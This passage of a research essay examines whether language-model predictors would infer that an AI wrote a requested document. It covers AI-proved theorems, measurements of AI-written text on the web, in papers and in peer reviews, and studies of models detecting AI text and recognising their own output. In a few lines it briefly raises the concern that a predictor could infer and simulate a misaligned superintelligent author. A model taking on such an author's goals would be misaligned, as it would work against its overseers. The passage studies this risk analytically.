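If that is right, the likely author depends on the kind of alignment research a user requests. A report on a training method that halves a measured rate of deception could well come from an AI. There is no agreed test for a plan to align systems much smarter than people, and the *TASTE* results give some reason to expect that a human wrote a convincing one, or at least chose among an AI's suggestions. The title that Hubinger and colleagues used, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", mostly describes plans of this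 kind. However, neither study compared people and AI systems at writing such a plan, and an author with poor judgement may still produce a good proposal if somebody else selects it.

### Clear explanation

The best recent evidence that people still explain mathematics more clearly than AI comes from the AI proofs themselves. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told her husband Scott Aaronson that it read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". Aaronson reports this in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) and adds that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the new proofs. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof reached more than 250,000 pages, and he called it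 an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*).

In both the spanning-tree paper and the 3-SAT paper, an AI supplied the central idea and people then worked on the presentation. This suggests that people have an advantage in exposition but doesn't measure it, because the proofs were new and extremely hard, and a human who had found them might have explained them badly too. The advantage may be temporary. Within five days of the announcement, a Lean version of the Riemann proof with only 76,000 lines was available, and Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. People may also lead in literary prose, but the Queneau experiment did not test which authors write better.

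A request often combines qualities that suggest different authors. Suppose the odds are 60 to 1 that a correct and important proof came from an AI, and that, among such proofs, clear writing is ten times as common in human work (an invented figure). If the request also asks for clear writing, the odds fall to 6 to 1. If the predictor also considers joint authorship, the most probable source may be a team like Khanna's.

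### The training cutoff

A predictor learns about AI progress only from its training data, which ends at a date called the training cutoff. Two models in use on the same day but with different cutoffs can therefore infer different authors from the same request. The table shows how the record in mathematics changed. Its last column is an estimate of what a good predictor would infer, as nobody has measured this.

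| Training data ends | What AI had recently done in mathematics | Probable author of a major new proof |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Failed to multiply numbers reliably | Human |
| August 2025 | Won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students | Human |
| Early August 2026 | Solved problems posed by Erdős | Uncertain |
| December 2026 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved hundreds of other problems | AI |

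The third row describes a time only a few months before the Riemann proof. On 3 August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still counted the Erdős problems as AI's greatest successes in mathematics. Later that month, Anthropic announced that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than it had been a week earlier. Williams recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

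A model trained on such text would have learned that AI was unlikely to prove the Riemann hypothesis soon, but it might still infer an AI author if a prompt established that a proof existed. Suppose the model assigned a 1% chance to AI finding a proof by the end of 2026, and a 0.1% chance to humans finding one without AI. If a proof existed by then, the odds would be 10 to 1 that it came from an AI. An early cutoff is therefore most likely to lead the model to infer a human author if the training data ends before AI had solved any notable open problem and the prompt doesn't give a later date.

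The record can also give a model a false picture of events before its cutoff. Companies keep their strongest models internal and decide when to publish, so the data shows what AI could do only after a delay. The data also includes false beliefs about AI. Aaronson complains that many readers refuse to accept that AI solved these problems, even when a computer has checked the proofs, and that their denials spread widely online. A predictor is trained on those denials as well as the proofs, and if it gives the denials too much weight, it may predict a human author for work that came from an AI.

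## How much AI-written text is entering training data

A language model learns from its training data how often AI systems write documents, and much of that data comes from the web. In the largest study, about a quarter of web pages in August 2026 contained AI-written text. Figures from other studies range from a tenth to a half, mostly because they count different things. AI text is spread very unevenly, and most of it is ordinary commercial writing, which limits how much it changes a model's predictions about superhuman authors.

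### The public web

Several of the main measurements use Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly copies a large part of the public web. Developers train language models on this archive, so its contents are a fairly direct guide to what future models will be trained on. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The share of pages with text that an AI had generated or edited rose from about 2% at the end of 2021 to about 24% in August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

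These figures include a correction for the mistakes of AI-text detectors, which are programs that judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Suppose a detector flags a share m of all pages. It wrongly flags a share f of the human pages and correctly flags a share c of the AI pages. If a is the true share of AI pages, then m = ca + f(1 − a), which gives

a = (m − f) / (c − f)

If a detector wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written pages (f) and catches 72% of AI-written ones (c), and it flags 20% of all pages, then the true share of AI-written pages is about 23%. The full statistical model follows the same logic but uses separate error rates for different kinds of page.

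To estimate f, Visokay and colleagues used 30 snapshots from before 2022, when almost no web text came from AI. Their main detector, a free model called Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English pages in those snapshots and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. A newer commercial detector from the same company flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, so Open Pangram's flags were almost certainly errors. Estimating c is harder. Nobody has a large set of recent web pages whose authors are known, so the researchers relied on test collections, where Open Pangram detected 72% of the AI text in one large English set but only 36% in other languages.

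A second detector was also run on pages with English text, but according to the fitted model it did hardly better than chance on web pages. The 24% estimate therefore depends mostly on Open Pangram, and on the assumption that it detects roughly the same share of AI text on the web as it did in the tests. If that assumption is badly wrong, the estimate would be off by more than the published margin of error, which is less than one percentage point either way.

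The Pew Research Center used the same free detector and got a much lower figure. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed signs that an AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

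Two other studies looked only at new pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages from the Internet Archive and ran a commercial Pangram detector on the longest paragraph of each page's earliest stored copy. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles and averages the results of three detectors. Mostly AI-written articles made up 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release, and their share has stayed close to 50% since early 2025.

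| Study | Pages counted | What counts as AI text | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by AI | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | Generated or edited by AI, corrected for detector error | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted by AI | 35% |
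| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by AI | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI-written | 50% |

### Why the estimates differ

The most important distinction is between all existing pages and recently added ones. A snapshot from 2026 still contains recipes, club newsletters and company histories from 2012, none of which an AI could have written. Pew Research Center's figures for the AI-written share are 10% of all pages and 35% of pages newer than ChatGPT. If undated pages were like dated ones, only about a quarter of all pages would be newer than ChatGPT. This estimate is rough at best, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and, as Pew notes in its methodology, they are not a random selection.

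The same distinction explains how Graphite's share can stay level while the share in Common Crawl keeps rising. If half of new pages are AI-written but only a quarter of existing pages are, each year's additions raise the overall share. That rise should slow as the overall share approaches 50%, but Visokay and colleagues found that it was speeding up, so something else must also have changed. People may be publishing more pages, rewriting old ones with AI, or using AI for product pages and other material that Graphite did not count.

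Estimates also depend on which pages are sampled. Graphite included only articles and lists, whereas Pew also scored forums, homepages and category pages. Search Engine Journal considers this difference the main reason for the gap between their figures. Dolezal and colleagues took one page from each site, so small sites counted as much as large ones. That probably raised their figure, because small sites contain more AI text.

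How a study treats mixed writing seems to matter less for web articles, because detectors classed most of them as either clearly human or clearly AI. Pangram's detector found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of Graphite's articles, and another detector, GPTZero, classed 6.4% as mixed. However, Graphite did not test either detector on AI drafts that a person had revised.

None of this fully explains why Visokay and colleagues put the share among English-only pages at 32.8%, more than three times Pew's 10%. Both studies counted old and new pages together, in the same archive and with the same detector, a month apart. The gap is partly because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which make up about 42% of the archive. If the same share of English pages are that short, and none of the short ones contain AI text, including them would lower the 32.8%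 to about 19%.

Pew also seems to have used a stricter detector setting. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT in Pew's sample, against 4.5% of older English-language pages in the other study. A stricter setting wrongly flags less human text but misses more AI text. To turn a true share of 19% into a measured 10%, however, it would have had to miss about half of the AI pages. That would be surprising, because Pew's researchers checked seven snapshots with a commercial Pangram detector and got similar totals. In tests by Dolezal and colleagues, an earlier commercial version caught every AI text longer than 50 words.

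Visokay and colleagues also removed menus and other standard page elements before running the detector, while Pew kept all the text on the page, which could hide an AI-written passage. Neither study shows which figure is right, so the share among English pages could plausibly be from 10% to 33%. All four studies used some version of Pangram, so an error shared by those versions would affect every figure.

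### Where AI text is concentrated

Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. The most central group includes WordPress, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the European Union. In August 2026, 11.6% of its pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central group. The two least central groups, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase in AI text since 2021.

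The two Common Crawl studies differ on the amount of AI text, but their findings on where it appears are very similar. Both found about twice as much on .com sites as on .org sites, and very little on American university (.edu) and government (.gov) sites.

| Type of address | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
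| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Pew's figure for .gov is based on only 669 pages, about five of which the detector flagged. Differences in language, page length or centrality could also have produced the gap between types of address. Visokay and colleagues checked this by estimating what the shares would be if every type of address had the same mix of pages. The share for .com fell to 26.4%, while .gov rose to 7.5% and .edu to 7.0%, so most of the gap remained.

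AI text appeared on 32.8% of English pages and 17.0% of pages without English, though the detector is much weaker in other languages. Among pages of 300 words or more, the share was 30.2%, about twice that of pages under 150 words. Models learn from tokens, and long pages supply more of them, so the AI share of the web's words could be higher than its share of pages. However, a long page counts in full even if an AI edited only part of it.

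Neither study measured genre directly, and a web address is a poor guide to it, but there are figures for some genres. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, which found AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local papers. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) estimated that 4.36% of 2,909 new English articles from August 2024 contained significant AI text. The flagged articles had fewer references and fewer links to other Wikipedia articles. Both figures are far below the share for web articles in general, which was close to half by August 2024, though the Wikipedia figure is now old.

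### Scientific papers

Research papers matter more to the argument than shop pages, because someone who asks for superhuman research is asking for a paper. Early estimates of AI use in papers were modest. According to *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), Liang and others found that AI use rose steadily across 950,000 papers from 2020 to 2024, fastest in computer science. Kobak and others estimated that AI helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024.

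Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "crucial", and also some very plain ones. Kobak's method uses sudden increases in these words across a whole field to estimate how many papers had help from AI. It doesn't identify which papers did, since many people use words like "crucial" without AI.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the method and applied it to 1.2 million biomedical papers. Let q be the share of papers that contain a given word. Let h be the share that would contain it if nobody used AI, which they estimate by extending the trend from 2018 to 2022. Let g be the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it, and β the share of papers with AI assistance. Then

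q = (1 − β)h + βg, so β = (q − h) / (g − h)

Nobody can observe g directly, but it can't be more than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible value of β, (q − h) / (1 − h). In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts (q), when the older trend would have given 33% (h). Dividing the 17-point excess by 0.67 gives 25%, so AI had a part in at least a quarter of the abstracts.

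One word gives a weak bound because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted the papers that contain at least one word from a long list. With a well-chosen list, almost every AI-assisted paper contains a listed word, so g is close to 1 and the lower bound becomes an estimate of the share. But if the list is so broad that almost every human paper also contains a listed word, 1 − h is close to zero and a small error in h changes the result greatly.

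By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 showed signs of AI assistance, up from 31% and 52% for the whole of 2024. Earlier studies found much less, largely because they reported the plain excess, q − h, which is always smaller than the true share.

The 89% counts any paper in which an AI helped with even one paragraph. In random passages of 255 words, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. In 2025, the share was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest, which suggests that many researchers use AI to improve their English.

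The weak point is h, the share of human papers that would contain these words today. Researchers who read a lot of AI prose may start to write like it, while others may avoid "delve" because it has become notorious. To test how much this matters, Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted marker words in 207,111 astronomy papers and estimated h under three assumptions. They estimate that 54% of papers in 2025 had AI assistance, with a statistical margin of eight points either way. The choice of assumption could add as much as 26 points. The excess of marker words in AI-assisted papers also fell by more than half between 2023 and 2026, so later estimates will depend even more on the statistical model used.

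Only 0.81% of the astronomy papers from 2025 disclosed any use of AI in the writing. Almost all the authors who disclosed it said they had used it for grammar, clarity or editing. In such papers, people did the research and an AI chose some of the words.

Papers that an AI mostly wrote are probably much rarer, and they too are unevenly spread. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found a higher share of AI-generated text among survey papers, which summarise other people's work, than among other papers. But there are far fewer survey papers, so the others included almost six times as many AI-generated ones. The total number of papers is also growing quickly. The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, a record at the time. In October it limited each submitter to two new papers a month, partly because of machine-written papers.

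### Peer reviews

Estimates of how much AI-written text appears in peer reviews, the reports in which researchers judge each other's papers, depend heavily on whether AI-edited text counts. Liang and others estimated that AI had substantially changed 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for EMNLP 2023, a language-technology conference. Pangram checked all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. It classed 21% of them as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

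Pangram sells the detector, but in its check on reviews from 2022, the detector did not label any fully human review as fully AI-generated. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares Pangram's method with a new one on the ICLR 2026 reviews of about 600 papers. Pangram's method labelled 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 32% as human reviews that an AI had refined. The new method, which looks more at content, labelled 5% as generated and 61% as refined. The total shares of reviews labelled as involving AI are similar (56% and 66%), but the shares labelled as AI-generated differ almost fivefold.

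A detector that labels text only as "human" or "AI" can't show whether AI wrote the text or just edited it. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) cautions that its own yes-or-no figures probably understate AI-assisted reviewing, because they mainly capture reviews with little human editing. The difference between writing and editing matters for a predictive model because a review that AI only edited expresses a human's judgement in an AI's words. Such a review is evidence of how AI systems phrase things, but little evidence of how they evaluate research.

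Rules may also reduce the amount of AI text. The organisers of ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, used watermarked PDFs to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but used it anyway. They flagged about 1% of all reviews, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). This is a minimum, since a reviewer could use AI without giving it the watermarked file.

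### From the web to a training corpus

Training data differs from the web as these studies measured it. Developers combine snapshots from many years, remove duplicates, discard most of what remains and add text from other sources, and each of these steps can change the share of AI-written text.

Combining old and new snapshots lowers the AI share. If half of a corpus came from the end of 2021, when about 2% of pages were AI text, and half came from August 2026, when 24% were, the corpus would be 13% AI text. Removing duplicates can raise the share again, because a crawler may collect the same old page many times. If a developer has ten copies of each of 100 old human pages and one copy of each of 100 new AI pages, 9% of the collection is AI text. Keeping only one copy of every page raises that to 50%. Deduplication therefore moves the AI share away from that of the whole web and closer to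 that of newly published pages. It also removes little AI text, because a chatbot that writes the same product description for a hundred shops will usually word it differently each time.

Quality filters can raise or lower the share of AI text in training data. A filter that removes advertising and thin commercial pages would discard much of the AI text, and giving extra weight to universities or Wikipedia would lower its share further, but a filter that discards short pages would raise it. Many developers also use a classifier that scores each page by its resemblance to examples of good text, and those examples may come from an AI. Some of the examples used for DCLM-Baseline, an open corpus from 2024, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of questions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. Such a classifier probably favours pages that read like GPT-4's answers, though it is unclear by how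 much.

The largest source of AI text may be the developers themselves. They often create synthetic data by having a model write textbooks, exercises and dialogues for training, or rewrite web pages in clearer prose. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a fairly small model from December 2024, on a mix of 40% synthetic data and another 15% rewritten web pages, according to its technical report. Nvidia's open corpus Nemotron-CC, from the same month, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which models generated 1.9 trillion, or 30%. Both figures are two years old, and the leading companies rarely publish the training mix for their strongest models.

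Synthetic data on this scale can easily outweigh the AI text that arrives by accident. If a developer used 30% synthetic data and filled the rest with web text that was 13% AI-written, AI text would make up about 39% of the total. The developer would have added about three-quarters of that deliberately, so even a perfect detector for AI-written web pages would remove only the remaining quarter.

### What this does to the prior

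The AI share of the training data sets the prior odds of an AI author, and a good predictor adjusts those odds for the kind of page. It has learned that some kinds come from AI much more often than others, and even a short prompt usually shows which kind a page is. On the figures above, the odds of an AI author are about 1 to 16 for a page on a .gov site and about 1 to 1 for a new online article.

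As with proofs, the date of the prompt matters. For a prompt that is clearly from 2026, the relevant figure is the share of new pages that are AI-written, which is higher than the share in the whole corpus.

A higher share of AI text in the training data does not automatically make a superhuman author more likely. Suppose a corpus contains 9 million human documents, 100 of them exceptional research, and 1 million AI documents, 10 of them exceptional research. If a prompt establishes that a document is exceptional research, the odds that an AI wrote it are 10:100. Adding 8 million AI-written product descriptions raises the prior odds of an AI author from 1:9 to 1:1. But it also makes exceptional research one-ninth as common among AI documents, which reduces the likelihood ratio by a factor of nine, so the odds for exceptional research remain 10:100.

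Most of the AI text that Visokay and colleagues found is more like the product descriptions than the research. A model trained on it learns that AI systems write for roofers and dog-walkers, and learns what that writing is like. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were more similar to one another than human-written pages were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. A model that has learned this should predict an AI author for a cheerful article about roof repair, but being right about the author of such an article has only small consequences.

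A few relevant documents affect a request for superhuman work much more than a large volume of commercial text does. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are a negligible part of an archive in which one snapshot holds more than a billion usable pages. But when a predictor is asked to continue the proof of an open problem, those manuscripts are far better evidence about the author than all the commercial text together. Developers could therefore reduce the AI share of a corpus considerably and leave this risk almost unchanged if they kept the proofs.

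This assumes that the predictor distinguishes between kinds of text. A cruder model might learn only that much recent writing comes from AI and apply that to research as well. The commercial text would then matter after all. In Laubrock's experiment, models told what share of texts came from AI adjusted by far too little or far too much, which suggests such errors are possible.

It also assumes that the model can tell which documents an AI wrote. Very few AI-written documents carry a label, as the disclosure rate in astronomy shows. If a model could not recognise AI prose, it would learn the new patterns, such as more frequent use of "delve", as changes in how people write, and its estimate of the author would hardly change.

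## Whether language models can tell who wrote a text

AI text in training data affects a predictor's inferences about the author only if the predictor can distinguish it from human text without labels. This ability creates another difficulty, because a model may then infer from its own earlier sentences that an AI is writing. The strongest assistants can now tell human from AI text almost perfectly when asked to. Researchers know much less about base models, and about what any model does with this ability when not asked to use it.

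### The strongest models as detectors

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no solved examples in the prompt (a zero-shot test), no list of candidates and no web access. Each model first listed features of the text, with quotations, and noted whether each pointed to a human or an AI. It then estimated separately how much of the prose and how much of the ideas came from an AI. The two can differ, as when a person retells a story that an AI invented or an AI polishes a person's essay.

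Ten models judged essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing from 24 public datasets, which yielded 36,427 usable documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts whose prose and ideas both came from an AI, the same share as the specialised detector Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by humans, a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

To measure progress, the researchers gave 860 of the documents to 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model had to identify whether the prose came from a human or an AI, and likewise for the ideas. An answer counted as correct only if both parts were right. The four possible combinations had equal weight, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 25%. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 27%, GPT-5.2 scored 59%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 91%. Across the 61 models with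 a general ability score, the correlation between that score and accuracy was 0.94.

Most of the remaining errors on prose involve texts that express human ideas in an AI's words. Fable 5.2 judged the prose of these texts correctly 81% of the time. Some of the errors barely count as errors, because the datasets label prose as AI-written even after a very light AI edit. In one dataset, the lightest edit changes about 2% of the words.

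Even if the models saw some of these public datasets in training, that doesn't explain their scores. On 200 stories that appeared after the training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction. Dates weren't decisive either, though Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it came from before 2022. When Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, the strong models changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on prose or on ideas, no more than they changed between two runs of the same prompt. As Bayes' rule predicts, the prior from the date mattered little beside strong evidence in the text.

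### Naming the company or the person

The same researchers had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models to name the source of each text. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the other eight companies, the best result was 35%. Those three models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, perhaps because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's output.

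They were much worse at naming the exact model. Fable 5.2 correctly named the model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company. A predictor could make the same mistake, recognising the style of a new AI but predicting an author with the abilities of an old one.

Fable 5.2 could also identify many human authors. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, was a programme co-chair of the ICML conference in 2020 and had access to 15,136 anonymous reviews. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of them. The reviews and their authorship had never been public, so it couldn't have memorised the answers and must have matched each review to what it had learned about the person elsewhere.

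The model was better at identifying writers it was more familiar with. To measure familiarity, the researchers gave it only a person's name and asked it to rate how familiar it was with that person from 0 to 3. It correctly named who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3, but none of those by people it rated 0. More reasoning helped mainly with people between these extremes. On comments from Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. For very familiar accounts, accuracy stayed just below 90%.

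Opus 5.5 usually could not identify a paper's author from its subject alone. When it saw only five keywords for each of 34 recent papers on language technology and had to guess who worked on the problem, it named a co-author for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% when it saw the title and abstract, and to 76% when it saw the full text and had to name an author.

These results suggest that models can identify an author far more specifically than as "human" or "AI", but the authors they recognise are those whose writing was common in their training data. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a misaligned superintelligence, and no such system has written text that a model could have learned from. A predictor could therefore infer such an author only by reasoning about who could have produced the text.

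### Smaller models that have the information but don't use it

Laubrock got nearly the opposite result from much smaller models. He used the same six base models and post-trained versions as in his test of the effect of a stated share of AI texts. To score their answers, he compared the probabilities they gave to the German words "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human) as the next word.

The material consisted of chat messages by students, segments of local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters, each with AI-written counterparts. The human and AI chat messages were especially hard to tell apart. Laubrock cut them to 25 words, and the AI versions came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were told to sound natural. Many of these versions also imitated a particular student's style, and some were revised to remove whatever other students thought sounded like AI.

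Besides the models' answers, Laubrock examined their internal states with probes, which he trained on texts with known authors and tested on other texts. The table compares the answers and the probes by how often a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score for "AI" than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing would give 50%. The figures are medians across models, converted from Laubrock's results.

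| Texts | Probes of internal states | Answers of base models | Answers of post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages, 25 words | 83% | 44% | 31% |
| Newspaper segments | 97% | 51% | 44% |
| Textbook summaries | 99.6% | 56% | 49% |

The probes separated the texts well, while the models' answers were close to chance or worse. A reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain the 31% figure, because it would lower every text's score equally. The models must have mistaken some typical features of human messages for signs of AI. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words and many nouns as signs of an AI author, although both were more typical of the students in this collection.

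Post-training made the answers less accurate in 14 of 18 comparisons that used the same prompt. The average loss was modest: a model at 50% on the measure above would fall to about 41%. The average loss was similar when Laubrock reworded the prompt, but individual results varied a lot, and two of the six model families no longer got worse with post-training when the question came before the text.

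A successful probe shows only that a classifier trained on labelled examples can find the information. The model may not use it. A classifier that counted words did at least as well as the probes, and much of the evidence is therefore in ordinary vocabulary. Probes that Laubrock trained on newspaper text ranked the chat messages backwards. So these models don't seem to have one general internal signal for "an AI wrote this". They represent many features of a text, and the features that point to an AI vary with the kind of text.

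Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, found equally clear information about authorship in English text. They had small models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences, then trained a classifier on each model's average internal state as it read its own summaries and the BBC's. Without seeing the article, the classifier could tell the model's summary from the BBC's in about 99% of pairs, even for a model with only a billion parameters. Ranking the summaries by the probability the Llama models gave them did no better than chance. The classifier may have succeeded partly because the BBC's house style differs from the model's.

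A small amount of training can make a model's answers better reflect the information it holds about who wrote a text. Laubrock fine-tuned one base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 news texts labelled with their true author type. The model then ranked the AI text as more likely to be AI-written in about 94% of pairs for the newspaper segments and 84% for the textbook summaries, but in only 34% for the chat messages. The probes showed little change in how the model represented the texts. The training had taught it to rely on features that identify AI-written news, and it applied them to chat messages, where they favoured the human text.

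### Why the two studies disagree

The models' strength is probably the main reason. GPT-4o judged the prose correctly only 55% of the time under the prompt that Desai and colleagues used, with mostly longer texts and a list of observations before the verdict. Most of Laubrock's small models would probably have done badly on that test too.

Text length also matters. The documents in the larger study averaged 751 words, and even Laubrock's probes did worst on the 25-word messages. But length can't be the only factor, because the small models also answered poorly on longer texts that the probes separated almost perfectly.

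The effect of language is harder to judge. The 0.01% false-positive rate applies only to English, but all of Laubrock's texts were German. The probes show that the models had picked up the relevant features of German text, so unfamiliarity with German could have affected only how they used those features to answer.

The two studies also differed in how much the models could reason before answering. Laubrock measured the first word of the answer, and for models that normally reason first, he left the reasoning section empty. Desai and colleagues asked the models to give evidence before their verdict. When the ideas were human and the prose was AI-written, this made GPT-6.1 Sol's judgement of the ideas more accurate by over ten percentage points.

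In Laubrock's pilot study, which falls between these extremes, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages as AI-written. Yet Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the prompt, whereas those of the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so in only 20% to 34%. Opus 4.6 had the order roughly right but set its threshold for answering "AI" far too high. Nobody has run both kinds of test on the same texts and models, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

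### Recognising their own text

A model might recognise AI text in general without recognising its own. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write texts of about 100 and 500 words, and asked each model whether it had written each one. The models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, while always answering "no" would have scored 90%. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

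For the longer texts, 97.7% of the models' guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated good writing with GPT and Claude. They were inferring the author from the quality of the text, though only from one AI to another, and the inference was mostly wrong. Outdated knowledge also contributed to the mistakes. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out because, it reasoned, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. In another, it answered "no" because it was not sure enough to claim the text.

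Part of this result no longer holds for the best newer models, which can name the company behind a text from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI almost every time. They still rarely identify the exact model.

Models can also react to their own text without answering any question about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through entropy, the uncertainty of a model's prediction:

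H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when it gives two tokens equal probability and all others none. Five post-trained models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers as if it were giving them. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers.

The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. One developer had released versions of a model from each stage of training, so researchers could see where the effect came from. The base model showed no difference between its own text and other models' text. A difference appeared after the model learned to imitate sample dialogues, but only for text in the assistant's part of a conversation. Further training on preferences between answers extended the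 difference to other text.

G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked one of these models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whether it had written one-sentence summaries of news articles. It gave a probability of 85% to 88% for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. It also identified its base model's summaries as its own, so it may have been recognising text it could have written rather than text it had written.

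The study also gave the model different characters to play, such as a pirate or a librarian, and asked which texts each character would claim to have written. For the more distinctive characters, the answers correlated with how much more predictable the text was for that character than for the ordinary assistant. This comparison resembles the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, with the assistant as the alternative author. These correlations come from a single post-trained model that had to answer a question, but they are some of the more direct evidence that a language model compares possible authors.

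### What is known about base models

There is little evidence on base models, to which the 2023 argument mainly applies. The six base models in Laubrock's study had information about authorship in their internal states, but their answers about who wrote a text were about as accurate as chance. Asking questions may be a poor way to test a model that has only learned to continue documents. One of the six answered "AI" for 89% of the chat messages when the prompt named the two options in one order, and for none when the order was reversed.

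G. and Lindsey's base models were no more confident about their own text than about text by other AIs. This isn't very surprising, since a base model learns to write like everyone in its training data and may not have a recognisable style of its own. The models may still be able to tell AI text from human text.

There are reasons to expect the strongest base models to be better at telling who wrote a text. Detection has improved in step with general ability, much of which comes from pretraining. A model trained on recent web text also predicts better if it can tell which pages an AI wrote, because those pages continue differently. But the best results in the study by Desai and colleagues all come from commercial assistants, and companies seldom release the base models behind them, so outsiders can't test this directly.

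### How generated text becomes evidence

A predictor treats every token in its context as evidence, including the tokens it has just produced. After n tokens, the odds that an AI is writing are

prior odds × [P(x₁ | AI) / P(x₁ | human)] × … × [P(xₙ | AI) / P(xₙ | human)]

where each probability also takes the earlier tokens into account. Even weak evidence adds up over a long text. Suppose that at certain points an AI writer chooses the most predictable phrase 90% of the time and a human writer chooses it 50% of the time (both figures are invented). Each predictable phrase then multiplies the odds of an AI author by 1.8. A predictor that starts at 10% reaches 17% after one such phrase, 54% after four and about 98% after ten.

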